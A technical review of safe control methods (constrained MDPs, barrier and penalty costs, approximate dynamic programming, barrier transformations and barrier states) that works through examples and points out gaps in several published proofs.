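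The solution is $S = GK$, where $G = I + Q + Q^2 + \cdots$ is the occupation operator and $G(i,j)$ is the expected number of visits to state $j$ in a run that starts at $i$. The failure probability is therefore the sum, over all states, of the expected number of visits times the chance of failing on each visit. The sum is undiscounted, so a failure after 30 steps counts as much as one after 10.

Wisniewski and Bujorianu illustrate this with a five-state example in which $d$ is forbidden and $e$ is the target. From $b$ the system moves to $a$ or $c$, from $c$ it always moves to $a$, and from $a$ it moves to $d$ or $e$. Every run from $a$, $b$ or $c$ passes through $a$ exactly once, so its failure probability is $p_{ad}$, the chance of moving from $a$ to $d$. The running costs at $a$, $b$ and $c$ are 1, 2 and 3, so the total costs are 1 from $a$, 4 from $c$, and $3 + 3p_{bc}$ from $b$, where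 $p_{bc}$ is the chance of moving from $b$ to $c$. One of the two available actions moves the system from $a$ to $e$ with probability at least 1/3, so a controller that uses it at $a$ keeps the failure probability at or below 2/3.

In this example safety depends only on the action at $a$ and cost only on the action at $b$, so the two never conflict. Suppose instead that at $a$ a quick action costs 1 and fails 20% of the time, a careful action costs 3 and fails 5% of the time, and the failure limit is 10%. A controller that always uses the same action must use the careful one, at a cost of 3. A controller that uses the careful action two times out of three and the quick one otherwise fails exactly 10% of the time and costs only 2.33 on average.

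### The duality theorem and a gap in its proof

Wisniewski and Bujorianu minimise $V$ subject to $S \le \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the highest acceptable failure probability. The standard approach is to choose a multiplier $\lambda \ge 0$ and minimise $V + \lambda(S - \varepsilon)$ without the constraint. For any $\lambda$, the resulting minimum is at most the constrained minimum, because the added term is zero or negative for every policy that meets the constraint. If the two minima are equal for the best $\lambda$, the problem has no duality gap.

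For runs that start at $a$ in the modified example, the best penalty is 13.3. The quick and careful actions then both score 2.33, the true minimum. The controller must randomise to achieve this minimum, since the best fixed action costs 3. Wisniewski and Bujorianu's linear program for deterministic policies would also return 2.33 here, even though no deterministic policy within the limit achieves that cost.

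Their theorem is that there is no gap when each state $i$ has its own multiplier $\lambda_i$. The proof replaces $\lambda_i S(i)$, the starting state's multiplier times the failure probability from there, with state $i$'s entry of $G(\lambda \circ K)$, where $\lambda \circ K$ multiplies each state's one-step failure probability by that state's multiplier. This moves the multipliers through the occupation operator, which is valid if they are all equal, because a common factor passes through any matrix. If they differ, the step fails in the paper's own example. For a run that starts at $b$, the replacement changes $\lambda_b\, p_{ad}$ to $\lambda_a\, p_{ad}$, because the system can only fail from $a$. With $p_{ad} = 0.05$, $\lambda_a = 10$ and $\lambda_b = 20$, the value drops from 1 to 0.5.

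The conclusion can also fail if one policy has to meet the limit from every starting state. Suppose $b$ now leads to $a$ or straight to the target with equal probability, and $a$ still has the quick and careful actions. From $b$, always choosing the quick action fails 10% of the time, which is within the limit, and has a total cost of 2.5. From $a$ it fails 20% of the time, so a policy that meets the limit from both states must sometimes choose the careful action, which raises the cost from $b$ to 3.17. The theorem's formula for the value at $b$ includes only $b$'s own multiplier, so that value cannot exceed 2.5.

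An older result avoids the problem. Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, which Wisniewski and Bujorianu draw on, as do Massiani and colleagues, proves that there is no duality gap in constrained problems of this kind, where the starting state or its distribution is fixed and each constraint's multiplier is a single number. This covers a limit on the failure probability from one starting state. To impose the limit from several, the designer adds a constraint for each state and sums all the constraint terms, each weighted by its multiplier, in one objective.

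Even without a gap, the right penalty does not guarantee a safe policy. At a penalty of 13.3, the quick action is as good as the mixture, so an ordinary learner may settle on the quick action and fail 20% of the time. A program that raises the penalty during training when failures exceed the limit, and lowers it when they fall below, still has to find and keep the right mixture.

Wisniewski and Bujorianu also offer a stricter rule that needs no multiplier. In every state, the one-step probability of failing may be at most $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$ times the one-step probability of reaching the target. For a 10% limit, the ratio is 1/9. The program can check this rule one state at a time and then run ordinary dynamic programming on the policies that pass. This keeps the overall failure probability within the limit. Their lemma states the converse, which is false. For example, a state with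 a 5% chance of failing in the next step and a 95% chance of moving to a perfectly safe state meets a 10% limit, but it breaks the ratio rule because it cannot reach the target in one step.

### Penalties in approximate value iteration

*Approximate Dynamic Programming for Constrained Piecewise Affine Systems* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2023) uses a finite penalty because it suits the neural network that approximates the value function. A piecewise affine system follows a different linear rule, plus a constant, in each region of its state space. For example, a pendulum swinging between two springy walls follows a different rule when it touches a wall. If the running cost is also piecewise affine, so is the value function after any number of iterations, and a neural network with ReLU activation produces functions of this kind. With a logarithmic barrier, the value function would no longer be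 piecewise affine and could be infinite.

He and colleagues set the penalty to $p$ times the largest amount by which the state violates any constraint, or zero if it violates none. When the safe set is a union of several regions, they compute this for each region and use the smallest result. For a linear system whose safe set is a single region with flat sides, a large enough $p$ can make the penalised value function equal to the constrained one wherever the constrained problem has a solution. They claim exactness only for that case. In general, the penalised value is at most the constrained one, and it can be lower because the optimal policy allows small violations.

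The program can add the penalty to the running cost or to the estimated future cost of the next state. In exact arithmetic, both give the same value for every safe state. Adding it to the running cost requires samples from outside the safe set, so that the critic learns the cost of violations. Adding it to the estimated future cost lets the program sample only states from which the system can still meet the constraints, and in the pendulum test this gave a more accurate critic. However, the program then has to compute that set of states, which is impractical for large systems.

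After ten iterations the pendulum controller worked well, but one trajectory broke the constraints by about 5%. Tightening the constraints by 10% and retraining removed the violation. He and colleagues then used a mixed-integer solver, which exhaustively searches all the flat pieces, to look for states in a chosen region where the fitted value function fails to decrease from one step to the next. If there are none, and the region lies inside the safe set, no trajectory that starts there can leave it. This proof is about the learned controller itself, so it holds even if the penalty was inexact or the fit was poor. The certified region was smaller than the one where simulated trajectories behaved well, and enlarging it by following trajectories for more steps makes the search exponentially harder.

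They also tested three cars following a leader, with limits on speed and spacing. The table compares their controllers, which use networks with 20 units per layer, to model predictive control. Feller and Ebenbauer also use this method, which replans at every step.

| Controller | Mean computing time per step | Total cost | Runs without violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model predictive control, 4 steps ahead | 0.16 s | 21.8 | 100% |
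| Learned value function, action optimised at each step | 0.09 s | 22.7 | 100% |
| Learned value function and learned policy | 0.0007 s | 23.0 | 99% |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning with a safety filter | 0.08 s | 29.8 | 85% |

The learned policy was more than 200 times faster than predictive control, but its cost was about 5% higher and it failed in one of 100 runs. Predictive control was guaranteed a perfect score because He and colleagues used only starting states from which it succeeds. Also, 100 successes in 100 runs are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3%.

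The safety filter did poorly in these tests, but *Learning-based control under constraints* (He, 2026), a dissertation that includes this work, concludes that filters offer stronger safety guarantees than penalties and apply to more systems. The penalty did better here because its policy had learned to account for the constraints during training, whereas the filter had to correct a policy trained without them.

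## Learning the controller by approximate dynamic programming

A designer who cannot solve the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation exactly can fit the value function and the policy to data instead. The method that Wisniewski and Bujorianu call pragmatic does this. In *Safe reinforcement learning*, Marvi and Kiumarsi (2021) add a barrier to the running cost and learn the controller from data recorded while another controller, which is already safe, runs the system. Marvi's dissertation, *Safe Control Design for Uncertain Systems* (2021), describes the method in full.

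### The barrier and its damping coefficient

The running cost is $Q(x) + u^\top R u + B(x)$, where $Q(x)$ is the cost of being away from the target and

$$B(x) = -\ln\frac{\beta h(x)}{\beta h(x)+1} = \ln\left(1 + \frac{1}{\beta h(x)}\right)$$

Here $\beta$ is the damping coefficient. (Marvi writes it as $\gamma$, which this report uses for the discount factor.) Unlike the plain logarithm, this barrier is positive at every margin and approaches zero far from the limit.

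In Marvi's account, a large $\beta$ favours the original objective and a small one gives a more cautious controller. The barrier's slope is $-1/(h(\beta h+1))$. At a margin of $h = 1$, this is $-0.5$ for $\beta = 1$ and $-0.09$ for $\beta = 10$, but close to the limit it is about $-1/h$ for any $\beta$. The coefficient therefore sets how far the barrier reaches into the safe set but has little effect on its slope near the limit. To give the barrier more weight there, the designer has to scale $Q$ and $R$ down.

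### Policy iteration with a barrier

The method starts from a policy $u_1$ that stabilises the system and keeps it safe. For each policy $u_i$ it finds the total cost $W_i$ by solving

$$\nabla W_i^\top \big(f + g u_i\big) + Q + B + u_i^\top R u_i = 0$$

and then improves the policy with $u_{i+1} = -\tfrac12 R^{-1} g^\top \nabla W_i$. The cart on its track shows how fast this can converge. With the recentred inverse barrier and $\mu = 1$, the optimal speed at $x = 0.9$ is 2.25. Starting from the policy $u = -x$, which gives a speed of 0.9 there, successive improvements give 3.27, 2.41 and 2.26. The first one overshoots because the slow starting policy lingers near the limit, which makes its total cost very steep.

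Marvi's safety theorem uses the fact that the total cost never rises from one policy to the next, so if the first policy has a finite total cost, all the others do too. She concludes from this that the barrier stays finite at every moment and the system never touches the boundary, but that does not follow. Her barrier grows like a logarithm near the boundary, so the system can reach the boundary at a finite total cost, even with a speed limit. The exact minimiser may still stay inside, as Malisani proved for some fixed-duration problems, but Marvi's theorem does not establish this.

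### Learning from recorded data

The equation for $W_i$ contains the dynamics $f$ and $g$, which the designer may not know. The off-policy version removes them. Suppose a behaviour policy $u$ drives the system while the program evaluates a different target policy $u_i$. The system then moves according to

$$\dot x = f + g u_i + g(u - u_i)$$

Along this motion $W_i$ changes at the rate $-(Q + B + u_i^\top R u_i) + \nabla W_i^\top g (u - u_i)$. The improvement formula gives $\nabla W_i^\top g = -2u_{i+1}^\top R$, so integrating over a short window of length $T$ yields

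$$W_i(x(t)) - W_i(x(t-T)) = -\int_{t-T}^{t} \left\{ Q + B + u_i^\top R u_i + 2u_{i+1}^\top R (u - u_i) \right\} d\tau$$

Neither $f$ nor $g$ appears in the equation, so the only unknowns are the cost $W_i$ and the next policy $u_{i+1}$. The program writes each as a weighted sum of chosen functions. Every window of recorded data then gives one linear equation in the weights, and least squares finds both sets of weights at once. The program can reuse the same recordings for the next policy, so it can evaluate a dangerous policy without running it.

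The data must contain more windows than there are unknown weights, and the windows must differ enough for the least-squares problem to have a unique solution. Marvi adds that some samples must come from near the safety boundary, since the barrier is negligible elsewhere. The behaviour policy therefore has to keep the system safe while taking it close to the boundary with noise added to its inputs. Designing such a policy requires some knowledge of the dynamics, as Marvi acknowledges, so only the learning step is model-free.

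### The lane-keeping simulation

Marvi tests the method on a simulated 1,650 kg car travelling at 27.7 m/s (about 100 km/h) that must stay within 0.45 m of the lane centre. The state consists of the lateral position, lateral velocity, yaw angle error and yaw rate. The task cost is twice the sum of their squares plus the square of the steering angle. Each lane limit has its own barrier, with $\beta = 0.95$ for the lower limit and $\beta = 2$ for the upper. The critic has eleven functions, ten of them quadratic, and the actor is a linear steering law with four gains, so there are 15 weights to find.

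Learning finished after six iterations. With the updated controller, the car stayed within the limits and its state converged to zero. Marvi plots the lateral position with and without the barrier but does not report total costs or repeated runs.

### Does the barrier leave optimality unaffected?

Marvi claims that the barrier "does not affect the stability and optimality of the designed controller" within a safe region, which she defines as one that contains the target and in which the barrier never exceeds $Q(x)$. No such region exists for any finite $\beta$, because $Q$ is zero at the target and the barrier is positive everywhere. Her theorem instead shows that the barrier tends to zero as $\beta h$ grows without limit.

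The lane-keeping settings are far from that limit. At the lane centre, the two barriers add up to $1.21 + 0.75 = 1.95$, using natural logarithms. The cost of lateral position, $2y^2$, never exceeds 0.41 anywhere in the lane. (Marvi's own numerical example fits base-10 logarithms, which would make the sum 0.85.)

The total cost is undiscounted and has no end time, so a cost of 1.95 per second at the target makes it infinite under every controller. The value function that the method is meant to learn therefore does not exist. For a car at rest in the centre, the left-hand side of the data equation is 0 and the right-hand side is $-1.95T$. No weights can satisfy this equation, so least squares spreads the mismatch over all of them.

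The unequal coefficients also move the minimum of the running cost off centre. At the centre the barriers have a combined slope of $-0.39$, and their sum with $2y^2$ is lowest about 3 cm towards the upper limit. On a straight road the car can travel steadily at any lateral position, so minimising the running cost would leave it 3 cm off centre. The simulated car converged to the centre instead because its steering law was linear. Such a law commands no steering at the centre, so a stable car settles there regardless of where the barrier has its minimum.

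Recentring would remove both the constant and the offset, but not the barriers' curvature. Near the centre, that curvature would add 8.3 to the task cost's 4, so the controller would penalise lateral error three times as heavily as the designer specified.

The other remedy is to raise $\beta$, but both coefficients would have to be about 440 to bring the sum at the centre down to 0.01. The barrier's slope 5 cm from the edge would then be 0.9, compared with 19 for $\beta = 0.95$, which leaves very little warning. The penalty for crossing the barrier is small in any case. With $\beta = 2$, drifting over the last 10 cm of the lane at 1 m/s adds a penalty of 0.27, the same as spending 0.14 seconds in the lane centre.

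### Cohen and Belta's online learner

Marvi and Kiumarsi's controller takes over only when learning has finished. The algorithm that Cohen and Belta published in 2020 learns while it controls the system, and it assumes that the dynamics are known. Its critic is

$$\hat V(y) = \hat W_c^\top \sigma(y, c(x)) + \bar B(y), \qquad \bar B(y) = \frac{s(y)}{h(y)+a}$$

where $x$ is the current state and $y$ a state close to it. The functions $\sigma$ have centres $c(x)$ that move along with the system, so a few of them can describe the value function locally. In the simulation there are three, centred on the corners of a triangle around the current state. The actor uses the same functions with its own weights, which continually move towards the critic's.

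To train the critic, the program computes the Bellman error, which is the amount by which the fitted functions fail to satisfy the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation:

$$\delta = \ell(x, \hat u) + \nabla \hat V(x)^\top \big(f(x) + g(x)\hat u\big)$$

For the cart without a barrier, with $\hat V = wx^2$ and $\hat u = -wx$, the error is $(1-w^2)x^2$, which is zero at the correct weight, $w = 1$. With $w = 2$, the error is $-0.75$ at $x = 0.5$ but only $-0.0075$ at $x = 0.05$. At the target, $x = 0$, it is zero for every $w$, so data collected there give no information about the critic's weight.

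With more weights, the learner also needs data from different states. Suppose $\hat V = w_1 x^2 + w_2 x^4$ and all the data come from $x = 0.5$. The weights (1, 0) and (0.5, 1) give the same slope there, and so the same action and Bellman error. At $x = 0.9$, the first pair gives a speed of 0.9 and the second a speed of 1.9. The learner cannot determine which pair is right near the end of the track using only data from the middle.

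Control engineers call the requirement for enough variety persistence of excitation. If $\omega$ is the vector of rates at which the critic's functions change along the motion, the usual version demands some fixed $c > 0$ and window length $T$ such that

$$\int_t^{t+T} \omega\,\omega^\top d\tau \ge c I \quad \text{at all times } t$$

Persistence of excitation is a condition on the regressor $\omega$, which many papers first scale to limit its size. It requires every combination of critic weights to have a measurable effect on the data in every time window. The traditional way to meet this condition is to add a probing signal to the control input, but the signal can push the system out of the safe set. Vamvoudakis, Miranda and Hespanha relax the condition by training the critic on stored data as well as current data.

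Cohen and Belta instead evaluate the Bellman error at simulated states near the real one. They know $f$ and $g$, so they can do this without moving the system. In their simulation, the program picks one random point at each step and gives its error 15 times the weight of the error at the real state. The point comes from a square less than 0.05 wide, so it is never more than about 0.035 from the real state. When the controller succeeds and the system settles at the target, the square and the rates in $\omega$ both shrink to zero, so the condition fails.

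### What happened in the simulation

Cohen and Belta tested the learned controller on the velocity-controlled point described earlier, which has to reach the origin without entering a disc. They ran it for 25 seconds with random initial weights between 0 and 4, and compared it with a controller that solves a small quadratic program at each step. The quadratic program treats safety as a hard constraint and progress towards the origin as a soft one, with a penalty of $p = 2$ on lack of progress. Both controllers avoided the disc, but only the learned one reached the origin.

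Cohen and Belta attribute the other controller's failure to the soft progress constraint, and note that no finite $p$ can ensure convergence. But the choice of $p$ matters a great deal in this example. For a point away from the disc, at distance $r$ from the origin, solving the quadratic program by hand gives a speed of $10pr^3/(5+2pr^2)$, up to the input limit. At $r = 0.1$, the speed is 0.004 with $p = 2$ and 0.44 with $p = 2{,}000$, while the optimal controller for the learned method's cost moves at 0.03. With $p = 2$ the point does approach the origin, but so slowly that it would still be about 0.07 away after 25 seconds. The comparison therefore shows a weakness of choosing $p = 2$ more than of step-by-step control.

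The learned controller's safety also comes partly from a term that is not learned. The slope of $\bar B$ enters the control formula directly, so it pushes the point away from the disc even before any training. With $a = 0.1$ and the barrier fully switched on, that slope is 25 at a margin of 0.1 and 100 at the boundary. At a distance of 2 from the origin, the largest initial weights give the learned part a slope of about 24, so the barrier's slope is larger at the boundary. This works because the controller sets velocity. For the car driving towards a wall, the slope of a barrier on distance has no effect on the brakes, so the controller would depend entirely on what the critic had learned.

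### What the convergence analysis guarantees

The exact safety proof requires a value function that goes to infinity at the boundary, but the fitted one stays finite there. With $a = 0.1$, the barrier term is 10 at the edge of the disc. In their theorem, Cohen and Belta try to address this by tracking the sum of the true value $V^*$ and the squared weight errors. If that sum stays bounded, so does $V^*$, and the system cannot reach a boundary where $V^*$ is infinite. They conclude that the safe set is forward invariant and that the state and the weight errors eventually stay within some bounded region, though the errors need not go to zero. They omit the proof from the paper but offer it on request.

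One of the theorem's bounds requires $V^*$ to be no larger than some increasing function of the distance from the target. $V^*$ is infinite at the edge of the disc, so the bound can hold only at points closer to the target than the nearest point of the disc. The theorem therefore does not cover a system that starts on the far side of the disc and has to go around it. The region it can cover contains no obstacle, which is the difficulty Mahmud and colleagues raised about needing a safe region before learning starts.

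The simulation's settings are also hard to reconcile with the theorem. One condition requires the actor's learning rate, 0.75, to be less than the sum of two terms. The first depends on how varied the simulated points are at each instant, and it is zero because a single point cannot determine three weights. The second is the critic's forgetting rate, 0.001, divided by twice its largest gain. The condition therefore holds only if that gain stays below 0.0007, and with so small a gain the critic would probably learn very little in 25 seconds.

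### Barrier forces for vehicles

Zhang and colleagues argue that a barrier in the cost tells the learner what to achieve but not how. Near a limit, that cost can also jump so abruptly from one time step to the next that the actor and critic weights diverge. They therefore build a repulsion from the limits into the policy itself:

$$u = v + \rho \nabla B(v) + K \nabla B(x)$$

Here $v$ is an ordinary learned action, and the other terms are "barrier forces" that grow near the limits on the input and the state. The program learns $\rho$ and the matrix $K$ along with $v$. Because $K$ can link any part of the state to any input, a barrier on position can act directly on the steering or the brakes, which Cohen and Belta's built-in term cannot do. The critic also includes the barrier, with a learned weight.

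The second addition is a look-ahead. The program uses a model to predict the next ten steps, adds up their costs, and uses the critic only to estimate the cost of later steps. At 0.05 seconds per step, the look-ahead covers half a second, so the program can detect a coming violation even if the critic's estimate doesn't reflect it.

In Safety Gym, a simulated navigation environment, the vehicle had to get past two static obstacles to reach a target. The tests compared the method with three deep learning algorithms that limit expected total cost.

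| Method | Collisions, random obstacles | Target reached | Collisions, obstacles in the way | Target reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three comparison methods | 9.5–10% | 90–90.5% | 80–83.5% | 16.5–20% |
| Barrier forces, no look-ahead when deployed | 2.5% | 97.5% | 23% | 77% |
| Barrier forces with look-ahead | 0% | 94.5% | 0% | 59.5% |

The last row shows a trade-off between safety and reaching the destination, since with obstacles directly in the way the vehicle never crashed but failed to arrive in two runs out of five. The barrier-force policy trained in 1.7 seconds on 5,000 samples, while the comparison methods needed over six hours and 330,000 samples. Much of that advantage comes from having a model of the vehicle's motion, which the comparison methods lacked.

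Two more deep learning algorithms used the same barrier cost with an ordinary policy, and neither converged after several attempts. This supports the argument that the barrier cost alone is not enough, although other settings might have worked.

Zhang and colleagues also tested their method on real vehicles. Using the learned policy, a small robot overtook a slower one on its path at every tested spacing of the reference points. Three versions of model predictive control avoided collisions but failed to overtake whenever the points were 7 cm apart. Each decision had to be made within 100 milliseconds. The learned policy took 0.04 milliseconds, while the other controllers averaged 94 to 140. A full-size electric car also followed a road and avoided obstacles while learning online.

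The convergence theorem for the actor and critic also depends on the data. It assumes that the critic's functions, taken together, always change by at least some minimum amount over the look-ahead. If these functions are zero at the target, as polynomials without a constant term are, the assumption fails as the vehicle settles. The assumption is also insufficient because it concerns only the size of the change. In the example of the cart with two weights, no change in the functions at $x = 0.5$, however large, can separate the weights (1, 0) from (0.5, 1). The proof incorrectly assumes that every error in the weights is visible in the data.

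### A barrier whose weight shrinks over time

Göhrt, Osinenko and Streif (2019), in *Adaptive Dynamic Programming Using Lyapunov Function Constraints*, use a barrier to keep the system stable while the critic learns. The designer has to supply a controller that already stabilises the system and a Lyapunov function $V$, which is a measure of distance from the target that falls under that controller at a rate of at least $k(x)$. The learned action must then satisfy

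$$\dot V + k(x) \le \epsilon$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small tolerance. The program replaces this constraint with a barrier of weight $\mu(t)$, which it lowers continuously, and adjusts the action by gradient descent.

This barrier enforces a limit on the action rather than the state. It grows without bound as the action approaches the limit, so the action stays within the limit for any positive barrier weight, however wrong the critic is. A bad critic worsens performance but does not make the system unstable. The scheme does not account for obstacles, but it can keep a system safe if all states with $V$ below some level are safe and that level is high enough for the tolerance not to matter. A system that starts among those states then stays there.

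In the case study, Göhrt and colleagues use $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $\mu = e^{-t}$, so the weight is below 0.00005 after ten seconds. They simulate 2,601 starting states on a grid and report lower costs than the supplied controller's. The example favors the method because the Lyapunov function supplied to the program at the start, $V = \tfrac12(x_1^2 + x_2^2)$, is also the exact optimal value function. Substituting it into the Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equation with the running cost $x_1^2 + x_2^2 + 0.25u^2$ confirms this. The constraint therefore never excludes the optimal action, as it easily could if the Lyapunov function were chosen without knowing the optimal value function.

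### When safety depends on convergence

In their 2023 paper, Cohen and Belta criticise this family of methods, including their own from 2020. These methods rely on the value function to prove safety while they are still learning it. Safety is therefore guaranteed only if learning converges, and convergence depends on excitation conditions that "cannot be verified in practice". In their simulation, a learner with a barrier in its cost function left the safe set before it had converged.

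The condition has three versions, which differ in the data they use. For data from the real system, a designer can add a probing signal, though it may not be enough to satisfy the condition. For simulated states over a period of time, the designer can try to choose paths that satisfy it. For simulated states at a single instant, using many points is usually enough, but the number required grows quickly with the number of state variables. A program can check this last version as it runs because it chooses the points itself, but this doesn't guarantee that the condition will continue to hold.

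Newer work has kept the excitation assumption. *Synthesizing Safety in Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control for Disturbed High-Relative-Degree Systems* (2026) trains its critic on sampled states of a barrier-augmented system with a worst-case disturbance, and its convergence result still assumes excitation conditions. *Safe Adaptive Feedback Control via Barrier States* (2026) moves the barrier from the cost to the state, but also learns the value function by approximate dynamic programming.

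Researchers favor these methods because they plan ahead. Marvi calls her approach "look-ahead and proactive", unlike methods that let an optimal controller run and override it when it is about to break a constraint. Cohen and Belta put the barrier in the cost for a similar reason. In 2020 they also pointed out that the safety of a step-by-step filter depends on how often the computer solves its quadratic program.

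A car 30 m from a wall at 10 m/s shows the difference. A filter that waits until the last safe moment lets the car coast for 20 m and then brakes at the full 5 m/s². A controller that plans the whole approach can brake at 1.7 m/s² from the start. The filter's abruptness is partly due to tuning. With the corrected margin and $\alpha(r) = r$ in the control barrier function inequality, the filter starts braking 20 m from the wall, and with $\alpha(r) = r/2$ it starts at 30 m.

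More importantly, the objection concerns the time before learning is complete, but the reply describes the controller afterward. Marvi and Kiumarsi's method can learn from recorded data, so the designer can check whether the least-squares problem has a well-determined solution and test the resulting policy in simulation before it controls anything. The least-squares check catches data that are plainly too uniform, though it does not prove that the fit is accurate near the boundary. Online learning leaves no time for these checks, because the unfinished policy already controls the system. The next chapter of Marvi's dissertation addresses safety during exploration, using a control barrier function as a hard constraint that alters unsafe inputs as little as possible.

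## Building the barrier into the state instead of the cost

A barrier in the running cost can make the value function very steep near the boundary, which makes it hard to approximate with a small number of smooth functions. Two families of methods change the state variables instead. The barrier transformation replaces each state variable with a stretched version that goes to infinity at its limits. The barrier state method keeps the original variables and adds the barrier's value as an extra state variable. Either way, the new problem has no explicit state limits, so the designer can use an ordinary learning algorithm.

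### Stretching an interval onto the whole line

Suppose $x$ must stay between $a$ and $A$, with the target 0 in between. The transformation is

$$s = \ln\frac{A(a-x)}{a(A-x)}$$

This is zero at the target and goes to minus infinity at $a$ and plus infinity at $A$. For the cart on its track, with limits −1 and 1, it becomes $s = \ln\frac{1+x}{1-x}$.

| Position $x$ | Stretched position $s$ | Change in $s$ per unit of $x$ |
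|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.10 | 2.7 |
| 0.9 | 2.94 | 10.5 |
| 0.99 | 5.29 | 100.5 |
| 0.999 | 7.60 | 1,000.5 |

By the chain rule, the cart's dynamics $\dot x = u$ become

$$\dot s = \frac{2u}{1-x^2} = (1+\cosh s)\,u$$

The learner works only with $s$. To control the cart, the program measures $x$, converts it to $s$, and applies the learned action unchanged.

*Safety-Aware Reinforcement Learning Framework with an Actor-Critic-Barrier Structure* (Yang, Vamvoudakis and colleagues, 2019) combined this transformation with actor–critic learning, but its learner needed persistently exciting data. Greene and colleagues relaxed that requirement in 2020 by training the critic at simulated states, which requires an exact model. Mahmud and colleagues then allowed the model to have unknown parameters. *Safety aware model-based reinforcement learning for optimal control* (2021) added a state estimator for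 systems whose sensors measure only part of the state.

### What keeps the stretched state finite

The change of variables does not keep the system inside its limits. Mahmud and colleagues give the example $\dot x = x + x^2u$ with limits −0.5 and 0.5. With $u = -x$, a system that starts at 0.1 reaches 0.5 after about 1.7 units of time and continues towards 1. In the stretched coordinates, $s$ goes to infinity as $x$ reaches 0.5. They prove that the stretched and original descriptions agree as long as $s$ stays finite, a step that earlier papers had skipped. The designer still has to show that the controller keeps $s$ finite.

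The protection comes from the cost, which in this method is quadratic in $s$. For the cart with running cost $s^2 + u^2$, the term $s^2$ is 1.2 at $x = 0.5$, 8.7 at 0.9 and 28 at 0.99, so the running cost still contains a barrier. This barrier grows only as the square of a logarithm, which is too slow to make the total cost of reaching the boundary infinite. The optimal action is $u = -s$. Although the end of the track is infinitely far away in the new coordinates, the cart can reach it from the centre at a finite total cost, which is at least $4\ln 2$, or about 2.77.

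Mahmud and colleagues remark that a designer is more likely to have a meaningful cost in the original coordinates, and that their analysis extends to such a cost with little change. However, using one can remove the barrier. If the cart's cost is $x^2 + u^2$, rewriting $x$ in terms of $s$ gives a state cost that levels off at 1 as $s$ grows, and the optimal controller is the same as without the transformation. This is harmless for the cart, but not for a system whose unconstrained optimum crosses a limit.

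The fit can also be poor near the limits. For example, the critic $\hat V = \tfrac12 s^2$ gives the optimal action near the centre, but at $x = 0.99$ it gives a speed of 266 towards the centre, while the optimal speed is 5.3. With a time step of 0.01, a single step would move the cart from 0.99 to −1.67, off the other end of the track. Mahmud and colleagues use critics that are quadratic in $s$ in both simulations, and they acknowledge that good functions for the transformed dynamics may be hard to find.

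### Only boxes

Because the method stretches each variable separately, the safe set must be a box, with a fixed interval for every variable. Cohen and Belta object that this restriction excludes collision avoidance. The restriction also excludes the stopping-distance margin, which combines distance and speed.

A designer can sometimes avoid this by changing coordinates first, for example by replacing the distance $d$ with $d - v^2/(2a)$ as a state variable. No choice of coordinates helps with an obstacle in the middle of a room, because the stretched coordinates fill the whole plane and the safe set has a hole.

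### How the transformed learner performed

Mahmud and colleagues first tested a system with two state variables, the first limited to between −7 and 5 and the second to between −5 and 7. It started at (−6.5, 6.5), close to a corner of the allowed region. They compared the final learned controller with a trajectory from numerical optimisation software, and did the same for a two-link robot arm with four state variables and unknown friction.

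| System | Cost, learned controller | Cost, numerical optimisation |
|---|---|---|
| Two state variables | 71.8 | 72.9 |
| Robot arm | 95.1 | 57.9 |

Both systems stayed within their limits while learning. The learned controller had a lower cost in the first row, so the software's trajectory was not exactly optimal by this measure. On the arm, the learned controller's cost was 64% higher, which Mahmud and colleagues attribute to the choice of functions in the critic.

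In the first test, the simulated states used to train the critic had values of $s$ between −2 and 2. This range corresponds to −5.1 to 3.9 in the first variable, so it excluded the starting point at −6.5. The critic therefore had only data from the system's own path near the limits.

They report that small changes to the learning gains made little difference, but a larger change on the arm, cutting the gain on the simulated states from 10 to 1, raised the cost to 304. They chose the critic's functions and initial weights by trial and error, which is acceptable in a simulator but could cause constraint violations on a real machine.

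The method also needs a fallback controller that keeps the system within bounds until the data can identify the unknown parameters. In the simulations, identifying them took at most about a hundred-thousandth of a time unit, so the simulations ran without the fallback. Noisy sensors would probably make this take much longer. The guarantee fails if the model is missing part of the dynamics, rather than just the values of a few coefficients.

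### Adding the barrier's value as a state

Almubarak, Sadegh and Theodorou (2021), in *Safety Embedded Control of Nonlinear Systems via Barrier States*, proposed a method that works for any differentiable margin. Take a one-dimensional system $\dot x = f(x) + g(x)u$ with the inverse barrier $\beta(x) = 1/h(x)$. By the chain rule,

$$\dot\beta = -\frac{1}{h(x)^2}\,h'(x)\,\dot x = -\beta^2\, h'(x)\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big)$$

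The barrier state is the recentred barrier, $z = \beta - \beta_0$, where $\beta_0$ is the barrier's value at the target. Its equation is

$$\dot z = -(z+\beta_0)^2\, h'(x)\big(f(x)+g(x)u\big)$$

For the cart, $h = 1 - x^2$ and $\beta_0 = 1$, so $\dot z = 2x(z+1)^2u$. At $x = 0.9$, where $z$ is 4.3, moving outwards at a speed of 0.1 raises $z$ at a rate of 5. If the cart starts inside the track and $z$ stays finite, it never touches either end. Keeping the cart safe therefore means keeping $z$ bounded, and control engineers have many tools for that.

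The equation has a flaw, however. Along any motion, whatever the input,

$$\frac{1}{z+\beta_0} - h(x) = \text{constant}$$

If the program starts $z$ at its correct value, the constant is zero and $x$ fully determines $z$. If it starts $z$ at 0.25 with the cart at the centre, $z$ will be 0.25 every time the cart returns there, and no controller can bring both variables to zero. Standard design methods require stabilisability, which means that some controller can bring the system to the target from every nearby starting point.

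Almubarak and colleagues therefore add a correction. In the version from Almubarak, Sadegh and Theodorou (2023), in *Barrier States Theory for Safety-Critical Multi-Objective Control*, it is

$$-\gamma\big(z+\beta_0-\beta(x)\big)$$

where $\gamma$ is a positive constant chosen by the designer, not the discount factor. The term is zero whenever $z$ is correct and otherwise pulls it back. They prove that some continuous controller can safely bring the original system to rest at the target if and only if one can stabilise the augmented system for some $\gamma$. The extra variable therefore cannot rescue a problem that has no safe solution.

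The designer doesn't need the input to affect the margin directly. For the car driving towards a wall, with $h = d$, the equation is $\dot z = (z+\beta_0)^2v$, which does not contain the braking force. A controller designed for the whole system can still use the brakes to reduce $v$, which slows the growth of $z$. The designer can combine several limits into one barrier state by adding up their barriers, but the limits then no longer have separate weights.

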